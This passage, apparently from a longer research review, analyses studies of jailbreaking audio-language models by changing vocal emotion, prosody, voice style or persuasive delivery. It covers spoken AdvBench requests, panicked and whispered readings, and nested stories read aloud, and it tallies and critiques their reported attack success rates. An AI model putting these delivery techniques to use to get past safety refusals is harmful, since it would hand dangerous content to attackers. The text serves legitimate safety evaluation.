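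Both studies used prepared recordings instead of live conversation, and both appeared before GPT-Live took over ChatGPT Voice in July 2026.

### Which models show a gap

The gap is largest in older open models that began as text models with real safety training and were later adapted to accept audio. Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio answered many harmful requests in speech that they refused in text. The SALMONN models show little difference because they build on Vicuna, which had no such training. They already gave harmful answers to more than half of the typed questions that came with an instruction.

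In commercial models, the gap between typed and spoken versions of plain requests is mostly a few percentage points. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o found a gap of two points, and JALMBench found two or three. Some kinds of request may be exceptions. *Beyond Text* reports a 25% success rate for technical questions simply converted to audio, and finds that weaknesses differ between providers.

A reversed gap, where speech gets the safer response, has at least two possible explanations. The Gemini models in *VoxSafeBench* refused spoken requests more often than typed ones, which is what a careful provider would want. InteractiveOmni gave less harmful answers to spoken jailbreaks without refusing them, and would probably become more dangerous if it understood speech better. The direction of the gap can also vary by model. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Phi-4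 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text, though both differences were small.

An average over such a mixture mostly depends on which models the researchers chose. Across the five models in Yang and colleagues' fairer comparison, speech added an average of 12.5 points, but no model's gap was within four points of that figure. Leaving out Qwen-Audio, which dates from 2023, halves the average to 6.3.

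## Vocal emotion with the words held fixed

Three studies published between October 2025 and July 2026 compared harmful requests spoken in the same words but with different vocal emotions. On some audio-language models, the emotion clearly changed how often the model gave a harmful answer. The size of the effect differed between studies, and no emotion weakened refusals on every model. For angry speech on Qwen2-Audio, one study reports an attack success rate of about 1% and another about 37%.

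### Six voices and ten models

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They turned 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, into speech with CosyVoice 2, an open text-to-speech program that can imitate the manner of a sample recording. The samples came from CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors speak with labelled emotions. Several of the same researchers later compared stories with other wordings on ten open models.

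CosyVoice 2 generated every recording in the same speaker's voice. Each request was recorded once in a neutral tone, and at low, medium and high intensity for each of five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness). This produced 520 neutral recordings and 7,800 emotional ones, or 8,320 in all.

At least three people labelled each recording, after scoring at least 95% on a trial with CREMA-D clips. If they did not all agree on the emotion and its intensity, the team redid the recording. People could therefore hear the emotions, though this does not show that the models could.

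The models received each recording with a typed prompt telling them to respond to it. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which a model always chooses the most likely next word, so the same input should produce the same answer every time. They scored each recording separately, so no emotion's score was raised by a best-of-N rule.

They measured the non-refusal rate, which is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase, and the unsafe rate, which is the share of replies that GPT-4o judged to have followed the request and given harmful information. The table gives unsafe rates, with the highest of the six voices in bold.

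| Model | Typed | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | **2.8%** |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | **0.4%** |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | **1.0%** | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.7% | **34.2%** | 22.3% | 28.1% | 21.7% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | 70.8% | **81.0%** | 72.9% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
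| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | **71.8%** | 67.8% | 67.5% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | **17.5%** | 12.8% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | **8.0%** | 5.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | **3.1%** | 2.6% | **3.1%** | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% | **4.8%** | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | 14.7% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 20.8% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

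The emotion that drew the most harmful answers varied by model. It was sadness on two models, anger on two, disgust on two and fear on one, and disgust and happiness tied on another. On the remaining two, SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT, the neutral voice drew the most. Averaged over all ten models, the five emotional voices had an unsafe rate of 19.9%, the same as the neutral voice, so an attacker who chose an emotion without first testing it on the target model would have gained nothing on average.

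The average includes some large effects in opposite directions. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 17 of the 520 requests when they were spoken in a neutral voice and to 88 when the voice was very angry. A fearful voice lowered SALMONN-7B's unsafe rate by more than 12 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues conclude that each model has its own blind spot, an emotion that tends to trigger unsafe answers. The smaller differences don't support this, because one of six voices will come out highest even if emotion has no effect. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the neutral rate is one harmful answer and the sad rate is six in 1,560 recordings.

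The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. When requests to SALMONN-7B were spoken in an angry voice instead of a neutral one, the model refused less often (its non-refusal rate rose from 82.7% to 91.3%) but also gave fewer harmful answers (its unsafe rate fell from 34.2% to 22.3%). On SALMONN-13B, typed requests had an unsafe rate of 48.5% but a non-refusal rate of only 30.4%, so at least 18% of replies must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material.

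On five of the ten models, typed requests got more unsafe answers than neutral speech.

### Mild, medium and strong emotion

To test whether stronger emotion has a stronger effect, Feng and colleagues compared the three intensities of the emotion with the highest unsafe rate on each model, excluding neutral speech. They report that medium intensity often posed the greatest risk.

| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High |
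|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 2.3% | **3.5%** | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, fearful | 1.2% | **1.4%** | 0.6% |
| SALMONN-7B, happy | **34.6%** | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| SALMONN-13B, disgusted | **88.1%** | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Typhoon-audio, angry | 71.0% | **74.2%** | 70.2% |
| SpeechGPT, sad | 15.6% | **17.7%** | 15.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6, angry | 3.5% | 3.7% | **16.9%** |
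| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 2.7% | 3.3% | **3.5%** |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 3.3% | **6.2%** | 5.0% |

Medium intensity was worst on only five of the ten models, low on two and high on two. Qwen2.5-Omni showed no difference. If intensity had no effect, medium would still be worst on at least five of the other nine models about one time in seven by chance.

Medium intensity's leads were also small, from 1 to 17 requests out of 520. The two widest gaps in the table contradict the pattern. On MiniCPM-o-2.6, strong anger was more than four times as effective as medium anger, and on SALMONN-13B, medium disgust was the least effective intensity by ten points.

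The results show that harmful answers do not reliably become more common as the emotion gets stronger. They support few other conclusions about intensity, because the researchers report its effect for only one emotion per model, chosen for its high rate of harmful answers.

### Emotional wording and emotional sound

Real callers in distress usually change their words as well as their voices. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately, using 200 requests from AdvBench and four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox.

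GPT-4 rewrote the wording of each request in seven emotional styles, and CosyVoice 2 varied the sound by imitating recordings of speakers who differed in emotion, age and sex. A classifier labeled each reply by whether it directly answered the harmful request.

Speaking the original words in an emotional voice raised the success rate by an average of 9.1% (apparently percentage points). Emotional wording reduced refusals more, getting 3.9 times as many replies without a refusal phrase. The exception was Ultravox, where an emotional voice had a much larger effect than emotional wording and multiplied the success rate by between 4.6 and 6.8.

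The Ultravox result is odd, because the model had behaved much like a cascade in Billa's news-sorting test. A model may ignore tone when the words alone determine the answer, but still react to tone when deciding whether to refuse. Or the emotional recordings may have changed which words the model recognised.

The effect of wording is hard to interpret because GPT-4 was advised to add filler words and pauses, make the sentence more complex and turn it into a question. A request rewritten this way is more emotional but also less blunt, and Li and colleagues say that the rewriting conceals intent better.

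They then built the method up in stages, allowing three attempts per request. These tests used a separate set of 50 requests.

| What the model received | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words, typed | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Emotional words, typed | 8.9% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Original words, spoken | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Emotional words, spoken | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
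| Emotional words, random voice style | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Emotional words, chosen voice style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Among the spoken versions, emotional wording added an average of 7.6 points, varied voice styles another 7.1, and choosing the style for each request another 7.7. The voice styles helped mainly on MERaLiON and Ultravox, and added only 1.9 points on Qwen2-Audio. The voices also varied in age and sex, so even that gain is not purely an effect of emotion.

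With the wording unchanged, elderly voices had a success rate 13.3% higher than children's voices on average, and male voices had a success rate 8.3% higher than female voices.

A small neural network chose the style in the last row. It learned from earlier attempts which combinations of emotion, age and sex suited which requests. On all four models it avoided anger and disgust and favored surprise and happiness. The chosen emotion set both the wording and the voice, so either the angry wording or the angry voice may have been unhelpful.

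The complete method raised success rates by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the attack it was added to, when transferred without further training to an October 2024 version of GPT-4o's audio model. These increases, too, reflect the combined effect of wording and voice.

The choice of speech program may affect results, which matters when comparing studies. *StyleBreak* reports in an appendix that replacing CosyVoice 2 with VoxInstruct lowered the success rate for plain spoken requests on Qwen2-Audio from 10.0% to 0.0%, even though neither program's recordings were meant to carry any emotion. The test set is small, so this is a difference of about five requests.

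### The same words in panic, anger and a whisper

Qian and Li (2026) report a far larger effect in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*. They took 100 requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, and had Microsoft's Azure text-to-speech service read each one in six ways. They removed five requests, three of them because speech recognition got the words wrong, and set all the recordings to the same loudness.

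The main target was again Qwen2-Audio. An answer counted as harmful only if two of three automatic judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama Guard 3 and a keyword rule) flagged it and it contained more than 50 tokens, or word pieces, of substance. On a sample of 200 answers, the combined verdict agreed well with human labels, with a score of 0.76 after correcting for chance.

| Delivery | Harmful answers | Rate | Pitch variation, compared with neutral | Words per minute |
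|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 of 95 | 4.2% | 1.0 | 150 |
| Panic | 38 of 95 | 40.0% | 2.4 | 185 |
| Anger | 35 of 95 | 36.8% | 1.8 | 175 |
| Fast | 32 of 95 | 33.7% | 1.1 | 235 |
| Commanding | 29 of 95 | 30.5% | 0.9 | 140 |
| Whisper | 28 of 95 | 29.5% | 0.4 | 120 |

Each row has one attempt per request, so the comparison between neutral and panic is fair. At least 34 requests got a harmful answer when spoken in a panicked voice but not when spoken in a neutral one. Chance cannot plausibly explain a shift that large.

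It is less clear that emotion explains the effect, because the five unusual deliveries have little in common besides being unusual. Fast speech expresses no particular feeling, yet it worked almost as well as anger. Whispering is slower and flatter than the neutral reading and panic is faster and more varied, yet both were at least seven times as effective as the neutral reading.

The commanding delivery also came from a different speaker. Azure's usual female voice could not go low enough, so Qian and Li used a male one. They treat this result separately, which seems right because Li and colleagues found male voices more effective even when the emotion stayed the same.

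### Six attempts against one

The study's headline figure counts a request as a success if any of its six deliveries works, and it is higher than the figure in any row of the table. By this measure, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 44 of 95 requests (46.3%), and GPT-4o's audio model did so for 15 of 95 (15.8%).

Qian and Li set these totals beside a single neutral attempt, which succeeded 4.2% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 2.1% on GPT-4o. They label the number of attempts clearly and say the comparison is not strictly matched. Even so, six attempts would beat one if tone had no effect at all. With six independent attempts at the neutral rate, the chance of at least one success on Qwen2-Audio would be

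1 − (1 − 0.042)^6 ≈ 0.23

or about 22 requests out of 95. The fair comparison for 44 is therefore closer to 22 than to 4.

Independence is a generous assumption, because some requests are harder than others. Even without that assumption, if every delivery succeeded on exactly four requests, the total would be at most 24, reached when no two deliveries succeeded on the same request. The actual total of 44 is well above that, so some effect of delivery remains after the correction on Qwen2-Audio.

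Qian and Li's study provides almost no evidence that tone weakens GPT-4o's refusals. If each request had six independent attempts, each with a 2.1% chance of success, about 12% of requests, or 11, would succeed at least once. In the study 15 did, and chance alone would produce 15 or more roughly one time in six. Qian and Li also do not report GPT-4o's results for each delivery.

The same correction shrinks their results for two other models.

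| Model | One attempt, typed or neutral speech | Six independent attempts at that rate | Six deliveries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 1.5% to 2.1% | 9% to 12% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.3% to 3.4% | 13% to 19% | 21.2% |
| SALMONN | 5.1% to 7.2% | 27% to 36% | 39.8% |

Under greedy decoding, a model that refuses a recording once will refuse it every time. Li and colleagues found that repeating plain recordings did not raise the success rate at first. Changing the voice changes the input, which gives the request another chance to succeed even if the tone itself has no effect.

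Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison of ten open models tried up to 20 voices per request, and its results show how far the formula can be from the measured rate. On Audio Flamingo 3, plain speech succeeded 22% of the time. If 20 attempts at that rate were independent, at least one would succeed for 99% of requests, but the measured figure was 55%. On Fun-Audio-Chat-8B, no request succeeded in plain speech, but 44% of requests succeeded in at least one of the 20 versions. Feng and colleagues warn that the mix of emotions among the successes is not evidence that any emotion caused them.

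Six neutral readings of each request, by different voices or with small random changes in the synthesis, would be a better control than the formula. If they produced far fewer than 44 successes, the unusual deliveries would account for the difference.

The number of attempts also affects the study's comparison of emotional wording with vocal emotion. The emotional wording adds urgency, anger or authority to the request.

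| Wording | Voice | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 4 of 95 |
| Emotional | Neutral | 11 of 95 |
| Neutral | Emotional | 44 of 95 |
| Emotional | Emotional | 48 of 95 |

Qian and Li conclude that the voice, not the wording, was the dominant factor. But the 44 in the third row equals the total for all six deliveries, and no single delivery scored above 38. The third row is therefore almost certainly a best-of-six score, or best-of-five if it leaves out the neutral recordings, while the first row is the single neutral attempt from the earlier table. The paper does not give the number of attempts for the two rows with emotional wording.

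For single attempts, the figures for an emotional or unusual voice range from 28 to 38, still well above the 11 for emotional wording. If the 11 is also a total over several wordings, the figure for a single wording is even lower. Voice therefore still ranks above wording in this experiment, but its lead is smaller than in the table. This ranking conflicts with *StyleBreak*, where wording did more than voice to reduce refusals on most models.

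### Recordings of real people

Nearly all the voices in these studies are synthetic, but Qian and Li ran a small check with three human speakers, who each recorded the same 20 requests. When the speakers were coached to sound panicked, 25 of 60 recordings got a harmful answer. When they spoke in a commanding tone, 19 of 60 did.

These rates, 41.7% and 31.7%, are very close to those for the synthetic versions, which makes it less likely that the high rates come from a peculiarity of Azure's voices. However, the researchers report no neutral recordings by the same people. The room noise, accents and uneven pace of human speech may be enough on their own to produce such rates in this set-up.

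The 60 recordings come from three speakers making the same 20 requests, so they are not 60 independent tests. If each request succeeded or failed for all three speakers alike, the panic result would be about as informative as eight successes in 20.

In a second check, Qian and Li played recordings through a smartphone one metre away. The model still gave harmful answers, though less often than when it received the files directly. They do not give full counts for this test and treat it as a pilot.

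### One per cent or thirty-seven

The studies' results differ most clearly for angry speech on Qwen2-Audio. Feng and colleagues found 18 unsafe answers in 1,560 recordings (1.2%), slightly fewer than for neutral speech, while Qian and Li found 35 in 95 (36.8%). Both counts use one attempt per recording, so best-of-N scoring doesn't explain the gap.

| | CosyVoice 2 test (2025) | Azure test (2026) |
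|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 95 from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| Source of the emotion | Imitation of acted clips | Preset speaking styles |
| Typed prompt with the audio | Yes, telling the model to respond | Not stated |
| Decoding | Greedy | Not stated |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Two of three judges, with a minimum length |
| Neutral speech | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Angry speech | 1.2% | 36.8% |

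The choice of judges cannot explain much of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results. In the 2025 test, only 3.0% of the replies to angry speech lacked a stock refusal phrase. Even if a judge counted all of those as harmful, along with every answer that GPT-4o flagged, the rate would be no more than about 4%. The 2026 judges were also stricter in one respect, because they ignored short answers.

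The choice of requests is also a weak explanation, because an easier set should raise the rate for neutral speech as well as angry speech, and the two neutral rates are less than three points apart.

The slightly less guarded set-up in the Azure test may have given emotion more effect, but it does not seem to explain the whole difference from the CosyVoice 2 test. Comparing odds allows for the different neutral rates. In the Azure test, the odds of a harmful answer were 4 to 91 for neutral speech and 35 to 60 for angry speech, about 13 times as high. The same increase from the lower neutral rate in the CosyVoice 2 test would have produced harmful answers to about 17% of angry requests, but the measured rate was 1.2%.

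So the explanation must be something that affects neutral and angry recordings differently. Speech synthesis is the obvious candidate, because two programs can both produce a voice that people call angry while changing pitch, pace and clarity in different ways, and a model may respond to only one set of changes. *StyleBreak*, which also used CosyVoice 2, is consistent with the smaller effect, since varied voice styles added only 1.9 points on Qwen2-Audio.

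A further hint comes from the Azure test, in which Qian and Li also rebuilt *StyleBreak* and ran it on the same 95 requests with the same judges. *StyleBreak* succeeded on 27 requests with six attempts at each, while a single whispered Azure recording of each request succeeded on 28. The recordings must therefore have made a large difference. But *StyleBreak* changes the wording as well as the voice, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

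The typed prompt may also have affected the results. In an earlier test of spoken questions, Yang and colleagues found that such a prompt can change Qwen2-Audio's answers considerably. *StyleBreak* suggests that differences in set-up can matter even more. Li and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio replied to plain speech without a refusal phrase 58% of the time, whereas Feng and colleagues report 6.9%. Both teams used CosyVoice 2 and requests from AdvBench. When they typed the requests, their figures were nearly the same, at 2.5% and 1.0%.

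Differences in how the two teams tested the model therefore shifted its refusal rate by about 50 points, with no emotion involved. *StyleBreak* told the model to answer the question in the audio without repeating it. The cause could be the exact prompt, the sample voices, the decoding or the list of refusal phrases.

A prompt that keeps the model refusing consistently might also hide an effect of tone that would appear with a different prompt or none. Qian and Li describe an attacker with audio-only access, which suggests there was no persuasive typed text, but they do not say what text, if any, came with each recording. The table of set-ups rules out neither this possibility nor a difference in decoding.

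Running both sets of recordings through both set-ups would largely settle whether the sound or the set-up caused the gap of more than 35 points. The sound would be the cause if the Azure recordings kept their high rate under the 2025 prompt and judge, and otherwise the set-up would be. Outsiders can do half of this experiment because Feng and colleagues have published their recordings, but Qian and Li have withheld theirs, along with their code, to avoid helping attackers. For now, the gap has no confirmed explanation, and neither figure can be taken as the effect of anger on Qwen2-Audio.

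### Inside the model

If a panicked voice weakens refusals, the change should be detectable in the model's internal activity. Earlier work on text models found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that is stronger when a model is going to refuse. Qian and Li estimated such a direction in Qwen2-Audio and measured how far recordings moved the model's activity along it, using 200 examples separate from their main test.

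Neutral speech scored +0.42, meaning it moved the model towards refusal. Fast speech scored −0.18, commanding speech −0.24 and panic −0.31. A related measure compared the model's activity with its average activity during refusals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Emotional speech lowered the match from 0.92 to 0.65.

These figures fit the idea that an unusual voice makes the model less likely to recognise a request as one it should refuse. However, a larger shift away from refusal did not always produce more harmful answers. Commanding speech moved the model further from refusal than fast speech did, but it got harmful answers to 29 requests, compared with 32 for fast speech.

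Correlations like these could be a by-product of complying and not its cause, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked 784 attention heads, small components that pass information between different parts of the input, by the score

I = AUC × |ΔRef|

AUC measures how well a head's activity separates harmful answers from refusals (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and ΔRef measures how much panic changed the match between that activity and the refusal pattern. The highest-scoring head had an AUC of 0.81 and a ΔRef of 0.27, for a score of about 0.22.

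Qian and Li then tested that head on examples they had not used to choose it, replacing its activity with activity recorded from benign inputs. The model gave harmful answers less often. Random replacements left its behaviour almost unchanged, and a halfway replacement had an intermediate effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the paper's main text gives only the direction of the changes, not their size. They call the head a candidate and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

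*StyleBreak* includes a cruder picture of the same kind. In three models, harmful and harmless requests were easier to tell apart as text than as speech, and the stylised recordings lay far from both. The picture cannot show how much of that shift came from the voice, because the stylised recordings also had emotional wording.

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had audio models rate the safety of spoken conversations. Changing the delivery changed some ratings even when the words stayed the same. Some of the effect remained after the researchers made the words unrecognisable and kept only the timing and the rise and fall in loudness, so the models were reacting to the sound itself. Qwen2-Audio was among them. The direction of the effect differed from model to model, and Audio Flamingo's sensitivity hardly changed.

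### Distress or unfamiliar sound

Qian and Li consider several reasons why delivery might matter, including that a distressed voice sounds like an emergency and makes the model more likely to help. Their results by topic seem to fit this, since the six deliveries together succeeded on 10 of 15 requests about self-harm but on only 4 of 14 involving hate speech. But the categories are small, and the paper doesn't break down the neutral-voice results by category, so the self-harm requests may have been more likely to succeed in any voice.

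Yu and colleagues, who added persuasive speaking styles to stories, similarly suggest that models respond to tone as a social signal. Both accounts predict that some emotions will work better than others for reasons a listener would understand. For example, a tearful voice should help a plea more than a disgusted voice would.

The alternative explanation is that safety training included too little speech of this kind, a gap like the one that may explain why stories work. If so, almost any unfamiliar delivery could weaken refusals, whether or not it expresses a feeling, and the most effective one would vary with each model's training. The results for fast speech and whispering on Qwen2-Audio fit this explanation better than the idea that the model responds to distress. So does the fact that no emotion was consistently dangerous across the ten models in 2025.

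The unfamiliarity of the sound does not explain all the results. Strong anger and mild disgust each had marked effects on one model, and SALMONN-7B gave fewer harmful answers to every emotional voice than to a neutral one. An unfamiliar sound can also make a model misunderstand the request, which would lower the rate of harmful answers rather than raise it.

A researcher could separate the two accounts by comparing emotional speech with recordings that are just as unusual but express no emotion, such as a calm voice at an odd pitch and pace. In the lemon cake example, the researcher would add a caller who speaks calmly but much too fast. If she got the recipe as often as the tearful caller did, the assistant would not be responding to the tears.

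### Smaller effects on newer models

These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, June 2026) tests some newer ones, though it measures needless refusals instead of harmful answers. It combines speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sounds that make it innocent, such as those of a kitchen or a sports match, then varies the emotion while keeping the words and background the same.

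| Model | Neutral | Fearful | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.8% | 45.5% | 44.5% |

The figures are the share of these harmless requests that each model refused. Emotion made Gemini refuse slightly more often and Qwen3-Omni slightly less often. For each model, fear and happiness moved the rate in the same direction, which would be surprising if the model understood what the speaker was feeling.

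Yang and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models for emotion, speed or the speaker's sex. They suggest that current models may be fairly insensitive to such details because they detect them poorly, and that the influence of a voice may become clearer as detection improves. A model that detects distress more accurately could learn to respond to it with care, or it could become easier to manipulate with convincingly faked distress.

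## Persuasive delivery added to a story

A caller who tells a story to get a forbidden answer will probably tell it expressively. To test stories and vocal delivery together, Yu and colleagues used text-to-speech software to read nested stories in five styles (authoritative, warm, urgent, emotive and friendly). They gave the recordings to GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni.

Yu and colleagues presented their January 2026 study that March at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its abstract reports a 98.26% success rate on Gemini, but the detailed results show that persuasive delivery hardly changed the success of stories on that model. Persuasive delivery made stories moderately more successful on GPT-4o Realtime, and the result on Qwen is unclear.

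### What a persuasive voice does to people

The styles draw on research with human listeners. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) asked 24 people to read the same positive review of a television twice without changing the words, once normally and once in a way that might persuade somebody to buy it. Each of 713 listeners then heard one recording. On a seven-point scale, their opinion of the television averaged 5.01 after a normal reading and 5.17 after one meant to persuade.

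Two further experiments also found small effects. Across all three, the averages differed by about 0.21 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary. In a fourth experiment, 1,313 people chose between two tasks, one of which a speaker had praised. The praised task was chosen by 76% of people when the speaker read normally and 81% when the speaker was trying to persuade them.

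The persuasive readings seem to have worked by making the speakers sound confident, which suggested that they really liked what they were praising. Speakers trying to persuade raised their volume and pitch and varied their volume more, but only the changes in volume predicted listeners' opinions. The readings worked even though listeners noticed the attempt to persuade them, but those who found the speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task.

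*Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) reports three other experiments, which changed the voice digitally. The first had 394 participants. According to a later review, *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021), a lower pitch made the speaker sound more confident and the message more persuasive. Some listeners had to memorise an eight-digit number while they listened, and they seem to have treated the confident voice itself as a reason to agree. Listeners who could concentrate had more favourable thoughts about the message.

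A confident voice may not help a speaker whose arguments are weak. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, studied listeners who were neither distracted nor especially motivated. Sentences that ended on a falling pitch made the speaker sound confident, and listeners then thought harder about the message, which increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.

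*Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) combined six experiments, with 3,958 people in total, using recordings slowed by up to 35% or sped up by up to 25%. Faster speech sounded more confident only up to a point. Above normal speed, listeners found the message harder to follow, and the quality of the arguments made less difference to them.

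### From listeners to language models

Yu and colleagues based each style on a piece of this research, but the match is loose.

| Style | Intended sound | Source of the idea | Subject of that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Low, steady and firm | Guyer and colleagues, 2019 | Speed, intonation and pitch as signs of confidence |
| Warm | Soft, with some variation in pitch | Guyer and colleagues, 2021 | Mainly confidence |
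| Urgent | Fast and clipped | Guyer and colleagues, 2024 | Speed and attention to arguments |
| Emotive | Calm and full of feeling | The CIVA model | Vocal emotion in persuasion |
| Friendly | Playful and relaxed | Van Zant and Berger | Readers' own attempts to persuade |

The friendly style relies on playful changes of pitch, although Van Zant and Berger found that volume mattered and pitch did not. The instructions to the speech software also specified accents, such as New York for urgency and Californian or Australian for friendliness. A difference between two styles could therefore come from the accent.

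None of the research on people shows that a persuasive voice will make a language model break a rule. Yu and colleagues say only that an attacker can exploit similar sensitivities if models have picked them up in training. They also cite the Media Equation, a theory that people treat machines as social partners, but it doesn't cover how machines respond to people.

The human results give only limited support for that condition. The listeners were forming opinions about products, policies and tasks, and nobody had told them to refuse. A confident reviewer persuades because she seems to mean what she says about the television. If the bakery's caller asks confidently for the lemon cake recipe, she is making a request, not giving an opinion that her confidence could make more believable. At most, she may sound like a manager who is used to getting her way. The effect of very fast speech is an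 even poorer guide, because it depended on people struggling to keep up, whereas a model that receives a complete recording may mishear it but doesn't get tired.

### The same story in seven versions

The nested stories came from DeepInception, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS read them aloud. The table gives success rates for the 520 requests in AdvBench, with the same wording in every row.

| What the model received | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
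|---|---|---|---|
| Typed story | 44.42% | 86.15% | 98.85% |
| Neutral audio | 48.07% | 84.03% | 56.15% |
| Authoritative | 53.65% | 87.69% | 79.48% |
| Warm | 56.35% | 84.42% | 80.90% |
| "Assertive clarity" (probably urgent) | 57.88% | 87.31% | 84.64% |
| Emotive | 54.23% | 87.50% | 78.65% |
| Friendly | 56.54% | 88.65% | 76.40% |

Yu and colleagues do not define "assertive clarity". The term probably refers to the urgent style, since the other four names match their list, but it also resembles "commanding clarity", their name for the authoritative instructions.

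The judge, GPT-4o, had to count a response as a violation if any part of it broke the policy, even if the response was labelled fictional, and describing illegal activities was a listed violation. These rules probably raise the success rates for all the stories, typed or spoken. They do not by themselves explain a difference between two voices, but a persuasive voice might only have made the model more likely to tell a crime story.

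On GPT-4o Realtime, neutral recordings succeeded on 250 of the 520 requests and the five styles on 279 to 301, an average gain of 7.7 percentage points. On 300 requests from JailbreakBench, the styles gained between 9 and 19 points. On 100 requests from a third collection, MaliciousInstruct, only the friendly style beat the neutral voice. The average gain was about 7 points when the three collections were weighted equally.

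Persuasive delivery multiplied the odds of success on AdvBench by about 1.36, close to the 1.40 found for a persuasive voice in the human experiment on choosing a task. This similarity does not mean that the two effects have the same cause.

The choice of style made little difference on GPT-4o Realtime. Averaged over the three collections, the five styles succeeded between 53.6% and 56.7% of the time. The spread would probably be wider if the model were responding to the styles' social meaning, since a stern demand and a friendly chat treat the listener in opposite ways. The result also fits the idea that almost any unfamiliar delivery weakens refusals, but the study did not test this.

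The styles gave no overall gain on Gemini. They averaged 3 points above the neutral voice on AdvBench, 2 below on JailbreakBench and 1 below on MaliciousInstruct. Across all three, the neutral voice and the average style both succeeded about 87% of the time.

Yu and colleagues say that, averaged across models, styled audio succeeds 10 to 20 points more often than neutral speech. But their detailed figures show an increase of 6 to 8 points, depending on the style, and about two-thirds of that increase comes from Qwen.

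### Choosing the best style afterwards

The study's main table compares typed stories with whichever of the five styles scored highest on each model and collection. The largest increase on GPT-4o Realtime was from 40.00% to 66.67%, on JailbreakBench. Switching from text to a neutral voice added 7.3 points, using a persuasive style added 12.7 on average, and choosing the best style after seeing the results added the last 6.6.

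Picking the highest of several scores favours lucky ones. This selection is milder than best-of-N scoring, because one style has to serve for every request, but it still raises the reported rate. If five styles were equally effective and their results independent, the best of them would exceed their true success rate p by an average of about

1.16 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of requests. For GPT-4o Realtime, that is about 2.5 points on AdvBench and nearly 6 on MaliciousInstruct. Since every style used the same requests, the real figures are probably smaller. On MaliciousInstruct the best style beat the neutral voice by 6 points, 55% to 49%, which is about what luck could produce.

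On Gemini, most of the gain from typed stories to the most successful delivery style came from the switch to speech. Typed stories succeeded on 73% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, neutral recordings on 90%, and recordings in the most successful style on 92%.

Yu and colleagues also compare typed stories with spoken ones in their breakdown by topic. They report that audio helped most with socially manipulative subjects, but that comparison included no neutral recordings.

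### Two sets of results for one test

A separate table compares typed stories, neutral audio and the authoritative style on AdvBench to isolate the effect of delivery, but its figures conflict with the detailed results for the same requests.

| Model | Neutral, detailed results | Neutral, separate table | Authoritative, detailed results | "Authoritative", separate table | Best style, detailed results |
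|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.07% | 48.6% | 53.65% | 57.9% | 57.88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.03% | 88.0% | 87.69% | 88.7% | 88.65% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.15% | 80.3% | 79.48% | 84.6% | 84.64% |

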